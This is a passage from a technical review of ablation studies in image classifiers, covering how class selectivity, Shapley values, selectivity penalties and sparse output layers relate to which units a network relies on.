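Recordings show which classes a unit separates. To test whether the network relies on that unit, researchers ablate it by fixing its activation at a constant, usually zero, and then measure how the output changes. A constant carries no information about the input, so any change in the network's decisions shows what the unit was contributing.

The four-class network with an animal unit and a cat unit, described at the start, shows how far separation and reliance can differ. Setting the animal unit to 0 changes the scores for the dog photograph to 0 for cat, 1 for dog and 2 each for ship and truck, so the network mistakes the dog for a vehicle. The cat photograph still gets the right answer, with 3 for cat against 2 for ship and truck, because the cat unit is enough by itself. The table shows which pairs the network can no longer tell apart after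 each ablation:

| Pair | Units that separate it | Fails without animal unit | Fails without cat unit | Fails without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat–dog | cat | no | yes | yes |
| cat–ship | both | no | no | yes |
| cat–truck | both | no | no | yes |
| dog–ship | animal | yes | no | yes |
| dog–truck | animal | yes | no | yes |

The animal unit separates four pairs, but removing it leaves only two of them unseparated. The cat unit separates three, and removing it leaves one unseparated. Either unit alone can separate cat–ship and cat–truck, so ablating one unit at a time would suggest that neither matters for those pairs.

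### Does class selectivity predict importance?

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) started most of the debate with *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. They ablated units in three image classifiers: a fully connected network for MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer residual network for ImageNet. They then compared the damage with each unit's class selectivity index, which, as described earlier, compares the unit's highest class mean with its average over the other classes. The index is 0 if the unit's average activation is the same for every class and 1 if only one class activates it.

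If an on/off unit is equally active for m of K classes, its average activity over the other K−1 classes is (m−1)/(K−1) of its maximum, and the index simplifies to (K−m)/(K+m−2). The table below shows the index at different breadths for ten classes. The last column is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the unit's state reduces uncertainty about the class.

| Classes that activate the unit | Selectivity | Pairs separated | Mutual information (bits) |
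|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 9 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 16 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 21 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 25 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.06 | 9 | 0.47 |

Selectivity is therefore highest for some of the narrowest units, but low selectivity does not reliably indicate high breadth. A unit that is off for just one class has a selectivity close to 0, yet it separates no more class pairs than a unit that is on for just one class. Mutual information ranks clean on/off units in the same order as breadth does.

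Morcos and colleagues found almost no relationship between selectivity and importance on MNIST (a rank correlation of 0.095). On CIFAR-10 the correlation was −0.428, so less selective filters mattered more, but early layers accounted for most of this and later layers showed no relationship. On ImageNet, too, highly selective filters were no more important than others. Repeating the analysis with mutual information gave qualitatively similar results. This was the study's closest test of whether broad units matter more, and it found that they do not.

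Other results in the study do link good performance to less specialized units. Batch normalization lowered the selectivity of the CIFAR-10 filters, raised their mutual information and made the network more robust to losing many of them. Among 200 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the five that generalized best also withstood ablation better than the five that generalized worst. According to *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), removing class-selective units does more damage in the first epochs (passes through the training data) than later.

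### Small overall losses and large losses for single classes

Removing a unit can sharply reduce accuracy on a few classes while barely changing the average over all classes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed units from AlexNet and ResNet-18 and measured the accuracy for each class separately. In an AlexNet trained to recognize 365 kinds of place, one unit responded to beds. Removing it reduced overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Averaged over all 365 classes, those two losses account for about half of the overall drop.

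Removing any single unit in the three plotted layers lowered overall accuracy by less than one percentage point. But in the last convolutional layer, removing any one of more than half the units lowered accuracy on some class by over ten points, and removing one that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50. The affected classes didn't always belong to an obvious category. In the ImageNet version, removing a filter that responded to signs on a white background lowered accuracy on ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles.

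The largest accuracy loss for any class needs a baseline, because with hundreds of classes some will do worse by chance. Suppose an ablation flips 5% of answers between right and wrong at random, with no overall loss. The worst of 365 classes would typically lose about five percentage points with 200 test images per class, and the worst of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would lose about ten with 50 images per class. Zhou and colleagues provided a baseline by rotating the layer, removing a random direction instead of a unit, and rotating back. Removing random directions caused smaller worst-class losses, so the damage depends on the units themselves.

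Selectivity was a better guide to this kind of damage. A simple classifier trained on units from three networks used each unit's selectivity for every class to predict which class would be hurt most by removing that unit. It was right for 38% of the units in two other networks, compared with 0.3% for a uniform guess. But Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, replied that the correlation between a unit's selectivity and its largest class loss was still relatively weak, with a magnitude of about 0.22. Some highly selective units were critical for one class, but many were unimportant. Selectivity is therefore better at predicting which class will be hurt most than how large the loss will be.

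Removing several units shows how many a class depends on. Zhou and colleagues repeatedly removed whichever unit most reduced the accuracy of a chosen class. On average, accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points after five removals and more than 40 after ten, while removing random units had a negligible effect. Each class therefore had a small set of important units. The overlap between these sets would be strong evidence of how much units are reused, but the study reports only the accuracy losses.

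Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024), in *Linking in Style*, examined whether the same units matter for different classes, using five dog breeds. They changed the activation of each of the 2,048 units in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50, used an image generator to produce a picture matching the new activations, and ran the classifier on that picture. They called a unit relevant to a breed if changing its activation changed the breed's predicted probability by more than 0.15 on average. Several units were relevant to only one breed and a few to more than one. One unit strongly affected every breed except the Border Collie, for which no unit passed the threshold. The effects of the 2,048 units were highly correlated between Chihuahuas, Weimaraners and Pugs, which suggests that the network recognizes these breeds in similar ways.

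This is weak evidence for single-class units, because a unit relevant to one of five breeds could be relevant to many of ImageNet's other 995 classes. The method also tests something different from ablation, because the generated picture can change many units at once. The result therefore reflects the visual feature associated with a unit, such as snout length, more than the unit's own role in the network.

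### Comparing units within a layer

*Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) found a flaw in comparing units from different layers. Amjad and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, ranked the units by mutual information with the class, and removed them in order. When they ranked all the units of an MNIST network together, removing the least informative first did more damage than removing units at random, which agrees with Morcos and colleagues. But when they ranked each layer separately, removing the most informative units generally did the most damage.

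This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. First-layer units individually carried little information about the class, but the rest of the network depended on them. Second-layer units carried more, although many were redundant. Ranking all the network's units together by this information therefore put the hardest ones to replace at the bottom.

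Since mutual information tracks breadth for on/off units, the within-layer result somewhat supports the idea that networks rely more on broad units. The result held for ReLU networks trained with a weight penalty or dropout, which switches off random units during training. It was weaker with sigmoidal units or batch normalization, so it may not extend to Morcos and colleagues' convolutional networks.

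In the CIFAR-10 network, the concentration of class separation also differed greatly between neighbouring layers. About 70 of the 250 units in the third hidden layer were active. Removing all the others had a negligible effect, but removing those 70 left the network unable to classify. In the fourth layer, which had 500 units, Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 of the most informative units before the network could no longer classify, even though 100 of those were enough for full accuracy.

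### Removing two units at once

In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) tested a small network with hidden layers of 20 and 10 units that classified 94.6% of MNIST digits correctly. Removing unit 12 from the first layer lowered accuracy by 44.5 points overall. Accuracy fell by more than 80 points for the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, by around 30 for 6 and 8, and by less than 10 for the rest. Removing unit 19 lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points, mostly because of errors on the digit 1. Four of the 20 units hardly mattered. The most important unit in this network therefore affected several classes, while a moderately important one mainly affected a single class.

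Removing a unit sometimes raised accuracy on individual digits. Without unit 3, overall accuracy fell by 25.4 points, but accuracy on the digit 5 rose by 5.7 points. A unit can push some images of a class towards the wrong answer while still raising overall accuracy.

Meyes and colleagues also removed units in pairs and compared the damage with the sum of the damage from removing each alone. If either unit is enough to recognize a class, the joint damage exceeds the sum, because the network fails only when both are gone. If the network needs both units, the joint damage is less than the sum, because removing either one already does all the damage. When they removed units 12 and 19 together, the network misclassified more than half of the sixes that it had still recognized after losing either one alone. Removing the units only one at a time would not have revealed that they back each other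 up for sixes.

Testing every pair is practical with 20 units, which form 190 pairs, but harder in a layer of 512, which has 130,816. Pairwise tests can also miss redundancy, because it can involve larger groups of units as easily as pairs.

### Averaging over combinations of units

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, dealt with this problem using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Imagine starting with every unit in a layer off and switching them on one at a time in a random order. A unit's contribution is the change in accuracy when it comes on, averaged over all orders:

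cᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)]

Here n is the number of units, the sum runs over all n! orders, S is the set of units turned on before unit i, and V is the network's accuracy with only those units on. There are far too many orders to test them all, so the researchers sampled orders at random.

Suppose accuracy is 90% with either or both of two identical units and 10% with neither. Removing only one unit doesn't change accuracy, but each unit's Shapley value is 40 points, the average of the 80 points it adds when it is switched on first and the 0 it adds when it is switched on second. If accuracy is instead 90% only with both units and 10% otherwise, each unit's Shapley value is again 40 points. Shapley values therefore credit units that single ablations miss, but they don't show whether either unit is enough or both are needed. Dixit and colleagues point out that individual contributions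 don't reveal such dependencies and that finding them would require analysing pairs of units.

They trained networks with one hidden layer of 5 to 200 units on MNIST, with an L1 penalty (on the absolute size of the weights), an L2 penalty (on their squares) or no penalty, and ran ten trials of each. They calculated each unit's contribution to overall accuracy and to the accuracy on each digit. In the networks with 200 units, they then removed either the 40 units that contributed most or the 160 that contributed least:

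| Training | Without the top 40 | Without the other 160 |
|---|---|---|
| L1 or L2 penalty | falls to chance | no loss |
| No penalty | falls to 50% | slight loss |

When the network was trained with a penalty, a fifth of the units were enough, and the rest couldn't replace them. Without the penalty, the top 40 units were nearly enough alone, but the other 160 still reached 50% accuracy, so the two groups partly duplicated each other. Whether a network relies on a minority of its units therefore depends partly on its training. Forty units is also far more than the minimum, since four on/off units can separate ten digits.

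To measure how evenly units share the work, Dixit and colleagues define an index of distributed computation:

D = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln N, where pᵢ = cᵢ² / Σ cⱼ²

N is the number of units. D is 1 if all contributions are the same size and 0 if only one unit contributes. Raising N to the power D gives an effective number of units, like the one used earlier for separation. Squaring gives large contributions extra weight and counts harmful units as if they were helpful. If 40 of 200 units contribute equally and the rest do nothing, D is 0.70, which overstates how distributed the contributions are.

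D fell as the networks grew, and fell further with a penalty. Part of the drop with size could come from the formula for D. If networks of every size used only the same 40 units, D would still drop from 1 in a layer of 40 to 0.70 in a layer of 200. The difference between penalized and unpenalized networks of the same size is better evidence, because N is the same for both.

### Hubs and the overlap between 4 and 9

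Each unit's contribution to each digit shows whether the important units serve many classes. In a network of 100 units with an L1 penalty, a few hubs contributed strongly to several digits and the other units contributed little. Without a penalty, contributions were spread more evenly, and some units helped with certain digits while hurting others. The L1 network is the clearest example here of a network relying on a few units for many classes. Some of this reliance is unavoidable, because when a penalty leaves few working units, those units have to do more.

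A hub doesn't necessarily separate many class pairs, though. A unit that is on for every digit except 1 could contribute to accuracy on nine digits, but it separates only the nine pairs that include 1.

Dixit and colleagues define the similarity of two classes as the extent to which they reuse the same neurons. They list every unit's contribution to each digit, then correlate the lists. In networks of 50 units, contributions were highly correlated for visually similar digits such as 4 and 9, or 3 and 8, so the units that helped the network recognize fours also tended to help it recognize nines. Meyes and colleagues' unit 12, whose removal hurt recognition of both digits, fits this pattern.

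This is reuse across classes, which differs slightly from reuse across class pairs. A unit that is on only for 4 and 9 separates both from every other digit, including in disjoint pairs such as 4–0 and 9–1, but it doesn't separate 4 from 9. So a high correlation between two digits may mean that they share the units that distinguish them from other digits, while the network uses different units to tell the two apart.

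The same method works on much larger parts of a network. The language model Mixtral 8x7B has 32 layers, each with eight "experts", blocks of units that the model switches between as it processes text. In the first six layers, the same experts tended to matter for arithmetic, identifying languages and recalling capital cities. In later layers, the important experts differed between the three tasks.

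Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, found that removing the 30 filters with the highest Shapley values effectively destroyed the accuracy of Inception-v3 on ImageNet. This shows that the network relies heavily on a few filters, but not that those filters separate most of the classes. A filter in an early layer can be essential because thousands of later units depend on it, even if its own activation carries little information about the class.

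### Keeping a random subset

Another approach is to keep a random subset of units and test how accurately a classifier works with only those. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, did this with the penultimate layers of networks trained on ImageNet, training a new linear classifier on the chosen units for each of four other image datasets. With a random 20% of the 2,048 units in a ResNet-50, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was within 5% of the accuracy with the full layer.

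The researchers report the share of units they could discard while keeping 90% of the full layer's accuracy. Converted into the approximate number of random units needed, the results are:

| Network | Units in layer | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Pets (37) | CIFAR-100 (100) | Flowers (102) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 100 | 50 | 260 | 260 |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 200 | 200 | 1,000 | 1,600 |
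| WideResNet-50-2 | 2,048 | 100 | 100 | 400 | 1,000 |
| VGG-16 | 4,096 | 200 | 200 | 800 | 800 |

This is strong evidence against a small privileged set of units in these layers. If 20 particular units of the ResNet-50 were indispensable, a random tenth of the layer would contain about two of them, and accuracy would depend heavily on which ones. But accuracy barely varied across five random draws. The datasets with about 100 classes, however, needed far more units, and a version of ResNet-50 with only eight penultimate units needed around 90% of them. The losses from dropping units also fell on a few classes, so average accuracy could drop only slightly even if the network no longer separated some class pairs.

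Because Nanda and colleagues trained new classifiers, their results show what information the remaining units contain, not what the original network relied on. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) comes closer to testing reliance. It kept random subsets of units in the final hidden layer and set the rest to zero, in a fully connected network and in wide residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Above a critical size, a random subset behaved much like a complete network whose final layer had that many units. *Shannon observables* (2025) found that information about the digits in an MNIST classifier generally became more redundant, and less dependent on particular units, during training.

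In *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations*, Mele, Castagna and colleagues (2026) recorded only the sign of each unit's activation and searched, without using class labels, for the subset of units that best preserved the distinctions between the layer's patterns. On MNIST, these subsets beat random ones of the same size, most clearly at very small sizes. So the choice of units matters when only a few are kept, and much less once the subset is large enough to include several units for each distinction.

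### Large weights and useful units

The size of a ReLU unit's weights is not a reliable measure of its importance, because the weights can be rescaled without changing what the network computes. Multiplying all of a unit's incoming weights and its bias by ten makes its activation ten times as large, and dividing its outgoing weights by ten cancels the effect. The network computes the same scores, even though the unit's outgoing weights are a tenth of their former size.

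*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, the elliptic curve study mentioned earlier, found that the units with the largest output weights were not the ones that best separated the two groups of curves. A probe on the 20 best-separating units, out of 512, reached an AUC of 0.992. The researcher also added up the weighted activations of units taken in order of output weight. The first five units gave an AUC of about 0.50, no better than guessing, while the first six gave 0.883 and the first 20 gave 0.956. The two approaches gave similar results only at about 200 units. The study shows that reliance can't be inferred from output weights, but with only two classes, it can't test whether units are reused across class pairs.

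In Dixit and colleagues' MNIST networks trained without a weight penalty, a unit's average weight had almost no correlation with its contribution when the network had about 50 units, which was just enough for the task. With a penalty, especially L1, the correlation was high at every network size. A penalty discourages large weights on one side of a unit and small ones on the other. This removes the freedom to rescale the weights, which may explain part of the difference.

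Individual weights show a similar pattern. *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses "neuron" to mean a single connection weight. At most about 25% of the largest tenth of weights were also in the tenth whose removal affected accuracy most. Chance alone would give 10%, so a weight's size is informative about its importance, but selecting the largest tenth misses most of the important weights.

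### How ablation can mislead

The effect of removing a unit can depend on the value that replaces its activation. Morcos and colleagues found that setting filters trained on CIFAR-10 to their average activation did more damage than setting them to zero. Amjad and colleagues occasionally found the opposite.

Both results are easy to produce. If a unit is at 10 for one class in ten and off for the others, its average is 1. Setting it to 0 affects only inputs from that class, but setting it to 1 also adds a little false evidence for the class to every other input. A unit that is at 5 for every input separates no classes and works like a bias. Setting it to its average changes nothing, but setting it to 0 shifts all the scores that depend on it and could hurt many classes. Dixit and colleagues set units to zero, so some of their hubs could in principle be units of this kind. Repeating the analysis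 with units set to their averages would show whether they are.

In any study that removes one unit at a time, a small loss in performance may mean that the unit does nothing or that other units do the same job. Retraining hides the network's reliance on the removed units even more. Meyes and colleagues removed a quarter of the filters in one layer of VGG-19, an image network trained on ImageNet, retrained it, and repeated the process until about 80% of the layer's filters were gone. Top-five accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the network's top five guesses, recovered to within four points of the original. This shows that the remaining filters can learn to compensate, but it doesn't show how much the original network relied on the filters that were removed.

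### Ablation by class pair

Most of these studies measure losses overall or for each class. A 23-point loss for youth hostels shows that the bed filter matters, but not whether the network now confuses youth hostels with hospitals, offices or something else. To compare reliance directly with separation, one would measure the loss for each class pair by counting, on the test images of classes a and b, how often the correct class outscores the other before and after the ablation. The results would form a table with one row per unit and one column per pair, like the table of separation scores.

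For penultimate units, this requires no further runs of the network. If h is unit u's activation for an image and c is the value that replaces it, the gap between the scores of a and b changes by

−(w_au − w_bu) × (h − c)

where w_au and w_bu are the unit's output weights for the two classes. One set of recorded activations is therefore enough to fill in all 23,040 entries for 512 units and ten classes, and to test groups of units together. For earlier layers, one has to rerun the network for each ablation, but a single run provides the scores for all 45 pairs.

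Redundancy would still make many entries small. Shapley values could help. Dixit and colleagues' method accepts any number of outputs, so it could use accuracy on the 45 pairs of digits instead of accuracy on the ten digits. For example, this would distinguish units that help the network recognize both 4 and 9 from units that help it tell 4 from 9.

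## Classifiers trained to share units more or less

Ablation removes a unit from a network that has learned to work with it. Even with better baselines, ablation can't show whether the network could have learned the same task with units that were broader, narrower or less informative. To find that out, researchers change the training and compare the accuracy of the resulting networks.

### Choosing which classes share a feature

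Antonio Torralba, Kevin Murphy and William Freeman published an early experiment of this kind in 2004 and a fuller account in 2007. They built object detectors by boosting, a method that adds simple tests one at a time, choosing each to correct the remaining errors. Each test checked whether one image feature exceeded a threshold, much like an on/off unit. Usually every class gets its own tests, but in their version each round also chose a group of classes to share the new test. Twenty classes can form more than a million groups, so the method built each group greedily, one class at a time.

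The number of features needed for a given level of performance grew roughly in proportion to the number of classes when each class had its own features, but roughly with the logarithm of the number of classes when features were shared. If ten classes needed 100 features, for example, 100 classes would need 1,000 without sharing and 200 with it. The shared features were mostly generic edges, while those chosen for one class at a time were more specific to that object.

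The minimum number of on/off units that can separate K classes also grows with the logarithm of K, but the two results concern different tasks. A detector mainly has to tell each object from the background. A test shared by chairs and tables gives the same evidence for both, so it helps find them but not tell them apart. The method also searches in every round for tests that classes can share, which ordinary neural network training does not do.

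### Penalizing and rewarding selectivity

For neural networks, Leavitt and Morcos (2021), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, added the class selectivity index to the training loss:

loss = cross-entropy − α × μ, where μ = (1/L) Σ (average selectivity of the units in layer l)

The sum runs over the L hidden layers. Averaging within each layer first keeps the wide layers near the output from dominating the sum. A negative α penalizes selectivity and a positive α rewards it. With α = −1, an average selectivity of 0.35 adds 0.35 to the loss, as much as the cross-entropy for an image whose correct class gets a probability of 70%.

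They trained 20 networks for each setting on CIFAR-10 or Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Lowering selectivity cost little, and in one case it helped:

| Network | Dataset | Reduction in average selectivity | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.22 | +2.0 points |
| ResNet-18 | Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.12 | no significant change |
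| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | by a factor of about 2.5 | none |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | by a factor of about 20 | about −2 points |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | by a factor of 5 | −0.5 points |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | by a factor of 10 | about −1 point |

Raising selectivity was much more harmful. Accuracy fell significantly even at the smallest reward tested (α = 0.1), and for ResNet-18 it dropped from about 52% to about 25% at α = 5. Leavitt and Morcos checked whether several possible side effects of the reward explained the losses. In ResNet-20 the reward produced many dead units, but an activation function that prevents dead units did not restore the accuracy. Most units still responded to over 80% of images when the losses appeared, so they had not simply become inactive. Nearly all units also changed their preferred class at least once during training, so the reward had not locked them into their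 initial preferences.

A shortage of units doesn't explain the drop in accuracy either. The last layers of ResNet-18 have 512 filters for 200 classes, enough for every class to have its own. Yet rewarding selectivity in only the last three layers still lowered accuracy immediately. This counts against the idea that networks would do better if training pushed them further towards the one-class units that some versions of neural collapse predict.

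### Less selective does not mean broader

A unit's selectivity index can fall without any change in how the unit separates classes, so the results for lower selectivity do not show that networks do well with widely shared units. Suppose a unit has a mean activation of 3 for cats and 0 for each of nine other classes, which gives a selectivity of 1. Adding 3 to every activation changes the means to 6 and 3 and lowers the selectivity to 0.33. Every separation score stays the same, and the next layer can cancel the shift with its bias.

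Such shifts can't be the whole explanation, because they don't change the mutual information between a unit's activation and the class, and the penalty lowered it. The drop also gives reason to doubt that the units became broader. For on/off units, mutual information rises with breadth, so it should have risen if the penalty had mainly turned narrow units into broad ones. More likely, many units became worse at separating any classes, though Leavitt and Morcos hesitate to draw strong conclusions from mutual information.

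They also ran a version that controlled d′ instead of selectivity. Their d′ compares a unit's preferred class with all the other classes together, and shifting the unit's activations by a constant doesn't change it. Raising d′ again hurt accuracy quickly, and lowering it did less damage. But lowering d′ did not improve ResNet-18's accuracy, so the two-point gain may come from some other effect of the selectivity penalty.

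A network with such weak units can still classify well when many weak differences add up, as in the earlier example of 1,024 units that each have a separation score of only 0.70. Correlations between units can also help, such as when one unit cancels a disturbance in another.

A network could also avoid the penalty by moving its selectivity from single units to weighted sums of units. Leavitt and Morcos tested for this by searching each layer for the most selective weighted sums. Even these became less selective as the penalty grew stronger, so the network had not just rotated its activations. In the final two convolutional layers, however, the most selective sums were about equally selective at every penalty strength. Class information near the output therefore seems to have survived in combinations of units even as single units lost it.

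The penalty also helped least in the layers near the output. When applied only to the last three layers, it raised ResNet-18's accuracy by less than half a point, at a narrow range of settings, and lowered ResNet-20's. When applied only to the first three layers, it improved ResNet-18's accuracy and had little or no effect on ResNet-20's. Much of the selectivity these networks can do without is therefore in early layers, where units influence the choice between two classes less directly.

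The penalty affects robustness as well as accuracy on clean images. According to Meta AI's 2020 summary of this research, lower selectivity made networks more robust to blur and noise but more vulnerable to images deliberately altered to fool them.

### Selectivity at the start of training

Networks may learn selectivity even if they can do without much of it. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* tracked selectivity in ResNet-50 over 90 epochs of ImageNet training. Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network during the first epoch, then fell within a few epochs in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group of layers.

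The researchers then penalized selectivity in the early and middle layers, starting at different times. A strong penalty (α = −20) from the beginning lowered accuracy for the rest of training. The same penalty did almost no harm when it started at epoch 5, and starting as early as epoch 1 gave similar results. When they applied the penalty from the beginning and removed it after a few epochs, the network took more than 20 epochs to recover. Rewarding selectivity during the early epochs didn't help.

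These results can be reconciled with the finding that networks can do without selectivity, because the two studies mostly used different penalty strengths. Leavitt and Morcos got their best result for ResNet-18 at α = −1. At that strength, ResNet-50 also trained about as well as without a penalty, even when the penalty applied from the start. Harm appeared at −5 and grew at −10 and −20. The strengths aren't exactly comparable, because the networks, datasets and penalized layers differ, but both sets of results fit the same pattern. A trained network needs little selectivity in its early and middle layers, but preventing selectivity from rising at the start of training makes the network harder to train.

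The proposed explanation is that the network starts out close to linear, so early and late layers represent images in similar ways. Late layers can then use crude class signals from early layers until the network learns something better. The similarity between layers was high in the first epochs and then fell, but the study presents the rest of the explanation as speculation.

If the account is right, some units in a finished network separate classes mainly because doing so helped the network learn earlier in training. This fits the ablations in the same study. Removing the most selective units from the trained network did less damage than removing random ones in the early and middle layers, but more in the last group of layers. Separation scores are therefore a better guide to which units the network relies on near the output than in earlier layers.

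### A penalty that turns units into class splits

A different penalty produces units that are almost perfect class splits. Sbailò and Ghiringhelli (2025), in *Latent Point Collapse on a Low Dimensional Embedding*, inserted an extra layer just before the output layer of a ResNet. The new layer has no activation function, so its units can be positive or negative. The training loss is

cross-entropy + γ × (sum of the squared activations in the new layer)

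The second term pulls all activations towards zero, more strongly the further away they are. The cross-entropy pushes them outwards to keep the classes apart, but this push weakens as the network becomes confident. The two balance at some distance from zero. Sbailò and Ghiringhelli started γ at 0.01 and raised it by 5% per epoch to a maximum of one million, which it reached after about 380 of the 800 epochs. By the end, the activations for all the training images in a class had shrunk almost to a single point.

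Each unit also took only about two values, one positive and one negative and equally far from zero. All the images in a class had the same value, so each unit divided the classes into two groups. To measure how distinct the two values were, Sbailò and Ghiringhelli fitted two normal distributions to each unit's activations and divided the distance between their means by their average standard deviation:

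| Dataset | Units in new layer | Penalty | Distance between the two values | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16 | yes | 30.7 | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64 | yes | 19.8 | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | yes | 16.9 | 94.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64 | no | 2.2 | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 | yes | 44.4 | 77.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 128 | yes | 31.8 | 78.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 256 | yes | 28.3 | 77.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 128 | no | 1.3 | 76.8% |

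The penalty, rather than a narrow layer, produced the two values, since they appeared at every width tested with the penalty and at neither width tested without it. Narrower layers made the values more distinct, however. An equal mix of two normal distributions with the same spread has two visible peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart, so the unpenalized units were barely split.

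At least some of the units in the 32-unit layer must have been broad, with several classes on each side. If every class sits at a single point, 77% accuracy on 100 equally common classes requires at least 77 different points, but 32 one-class units could distinguish at most 33 classes.

Most of the splits were probably close to even. For a given spacing between the class points, the penalty is smallest when the points average to zero. If a unit's two values are equally far from zero, they average to zero over the classes only when half the classes take each value. For CIFAR-10 that means five against five, so each unit would separate 25 of the 45 pairs, the most any split can. In a layer of 64 such units, about 36 would separate the average pair. This estimate comes from the loss, not from counting the classes on each side, and Sbailò and Ghiringhelli have no full explanation for why the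 two values appear.

The small accuracy gains are less certain than the finding that units take two values, because the researchers chose the best of four learning rates by test accuracy. Still, the results show that units can act as clean class splits without any loss of accuracy. The penalized networks were also far more robust. Changing a CIFAR-10 prediction took a perturbation of 59% of the input's size with 64 penalized units, compared with 1.3% in the ordinary network. Sbailò and Ghiringhelli attribute this to wider gaps between classes relative to the spread within each class. Broad splits might also help, as spare bits do in error-correcting codes, but the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

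### Training on some classes and separating others

If a distinction learned for one pair of classes is useful for others, a network trained on a few classes should also separate classes it was never trained on. To test this, Baena, Drumetz and Gripon (2024), in *On Transfer in Classification*, took the features from a network's last hidden layer and trained a small linear classifier, or head, on each pair from a subset of the classes. Each head divides the feature space in two. They then measured coverage, with heads in place of units, by counting how many pairs from the full set of classes at least one head separated with an error below a chosen limit.

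They started with two pretrained networks, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, and also trained or fine-tuned networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, which has 210 subsets of four classes and 210 of six. Training on some pairs of classes produced much more general distinctions than training on others. With the fine-tuned networks, the head for airplane and bird separated the most pairs, while the head for cat and dog separated the fewest. The best four classes for fine-tuning were deer, dog, horse and ship, and the best subsets always included at least one class that wasn't an animal.

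The number of pairs that a subset's heads separated before fine-tuning predicted the number afterwards fairly well. With the ResNet-50, the correlation was 0.76 for subsets of four classes and 0.79 for subsets of six. For new networks trained from scratch on the same subsets, the correlations were 0.68 and 0.47. Which distinctions generalize therefore depends partly on the classes and partly on the network.

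Baena and colleagues also looked for pairs of new classes that heads trained on other classes rarely separated. In a small version of ImageNet, these included crab and ant, and lion and bus. The researchers suggest that lions and buses were hard to separate because both often appeared against grass. Such pairs were also harder for other networks to learn from a single example of each class. Accuracy was 86% on the hardest pairs and 94% on the easiest.

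This measures reuse of the whole representation, because a head can use every feature. Heads for airplane–bird and ship–deer might divide the classes in the same way while giving their largest weights to different units. A head might also separate many pairs even though no single unit separates any of them well. To measure reuse of units, one could repeat the count with single units instead of heads, using a network trained on only some of the classes.

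### Output layers with few connections

Another way to force sharing is to limit how many features the output layer can use. In 2021, Eric Wong, Shibani Santurkar and Aleksander Madry left a trained network unchanged and fitted a new output layer with a penalty that set most of its weights to zero. On ImageNet, using about 20 of the 2,048 features for each class kept accuracy within about 5% of the best.

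Each of the 1,000 classes uses 20 features, for 20,000 connections in total, so each feature must connect to about ten classes on average, or more if some features are unused. A feature that is on for exactly ten of the 1,000 classes separates 9,900 pairs of classes, or 2% of all pairs. This breadth is narrow, but it is ten times that of a one-class unit.

Research led by Thomas Norrenbrock also limits the total number of features. The SLDD-Model, introduced in "Take 5" (2022), uses only 50 features in total and five per class. On four image datasets, it kept 97% to 100% of the accuracy of a network with 2,048 features. The method first trains the network with a loss term that encourages features to differ. It then selects 50 of them, fits a sparse output layer and retrains the rest of the network to suit that layer.

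Its successors simplified the connections. Q-SENN (2024) allows a feature to count for a class, against it or not at all, and each class uses about five features on average. QPM (2025) removes the negative connections and represents each class as just a short list of features, typically five, which other classes also use. It finds the lists by solving an optimization problem that accounts for how similar the classes and features are.

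With 50 features and five per class, the number of classes determines the average amount of sharing. For 200 species of birds, a common test for these models, there are 1,000 connections, or an average of 20 species per feature. If each feature is on only for its own 20 species, it separates 20 × 180 = 3,600 of the 19,900 pairs, a breadth of 18%. The models need only a small fraction of the more than two million possible codes, each a choice of five features out of 50.

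Connections are only a rough guide to separation, because a feature can be active for a species it isn't connected to. If two species share four of their five features, the network has only the two unshared features, one for each species, to tell them apart. If either is unreliable, the network may confuse the two species, even though both have plenty of features that distinguish them from other birds.

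### From forced sharing to ordinary training

Forced sharing shows what a network can do, not what it does by default. Fifty features can't give each of 200 species its own unit, so every successful model of that size must share them, whatever an unrestricted network would learn. Similarly, the two-valued units show that broad splits are compatible with high accuracy, but ordinary training without the penalty did not produce clean splits in the matching layer.

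The experiment by Wong and colleagues is closer to ordinary training because the features came from a network that learned without a limit on its connections. The new output layer could classify well with a few features per class, so those features must have carried most of the necessary information. But this doesn't show that the original output layer relied on the same features. A penalty on connections may also favour features that help with many classes over equally informative features that help with fewer.

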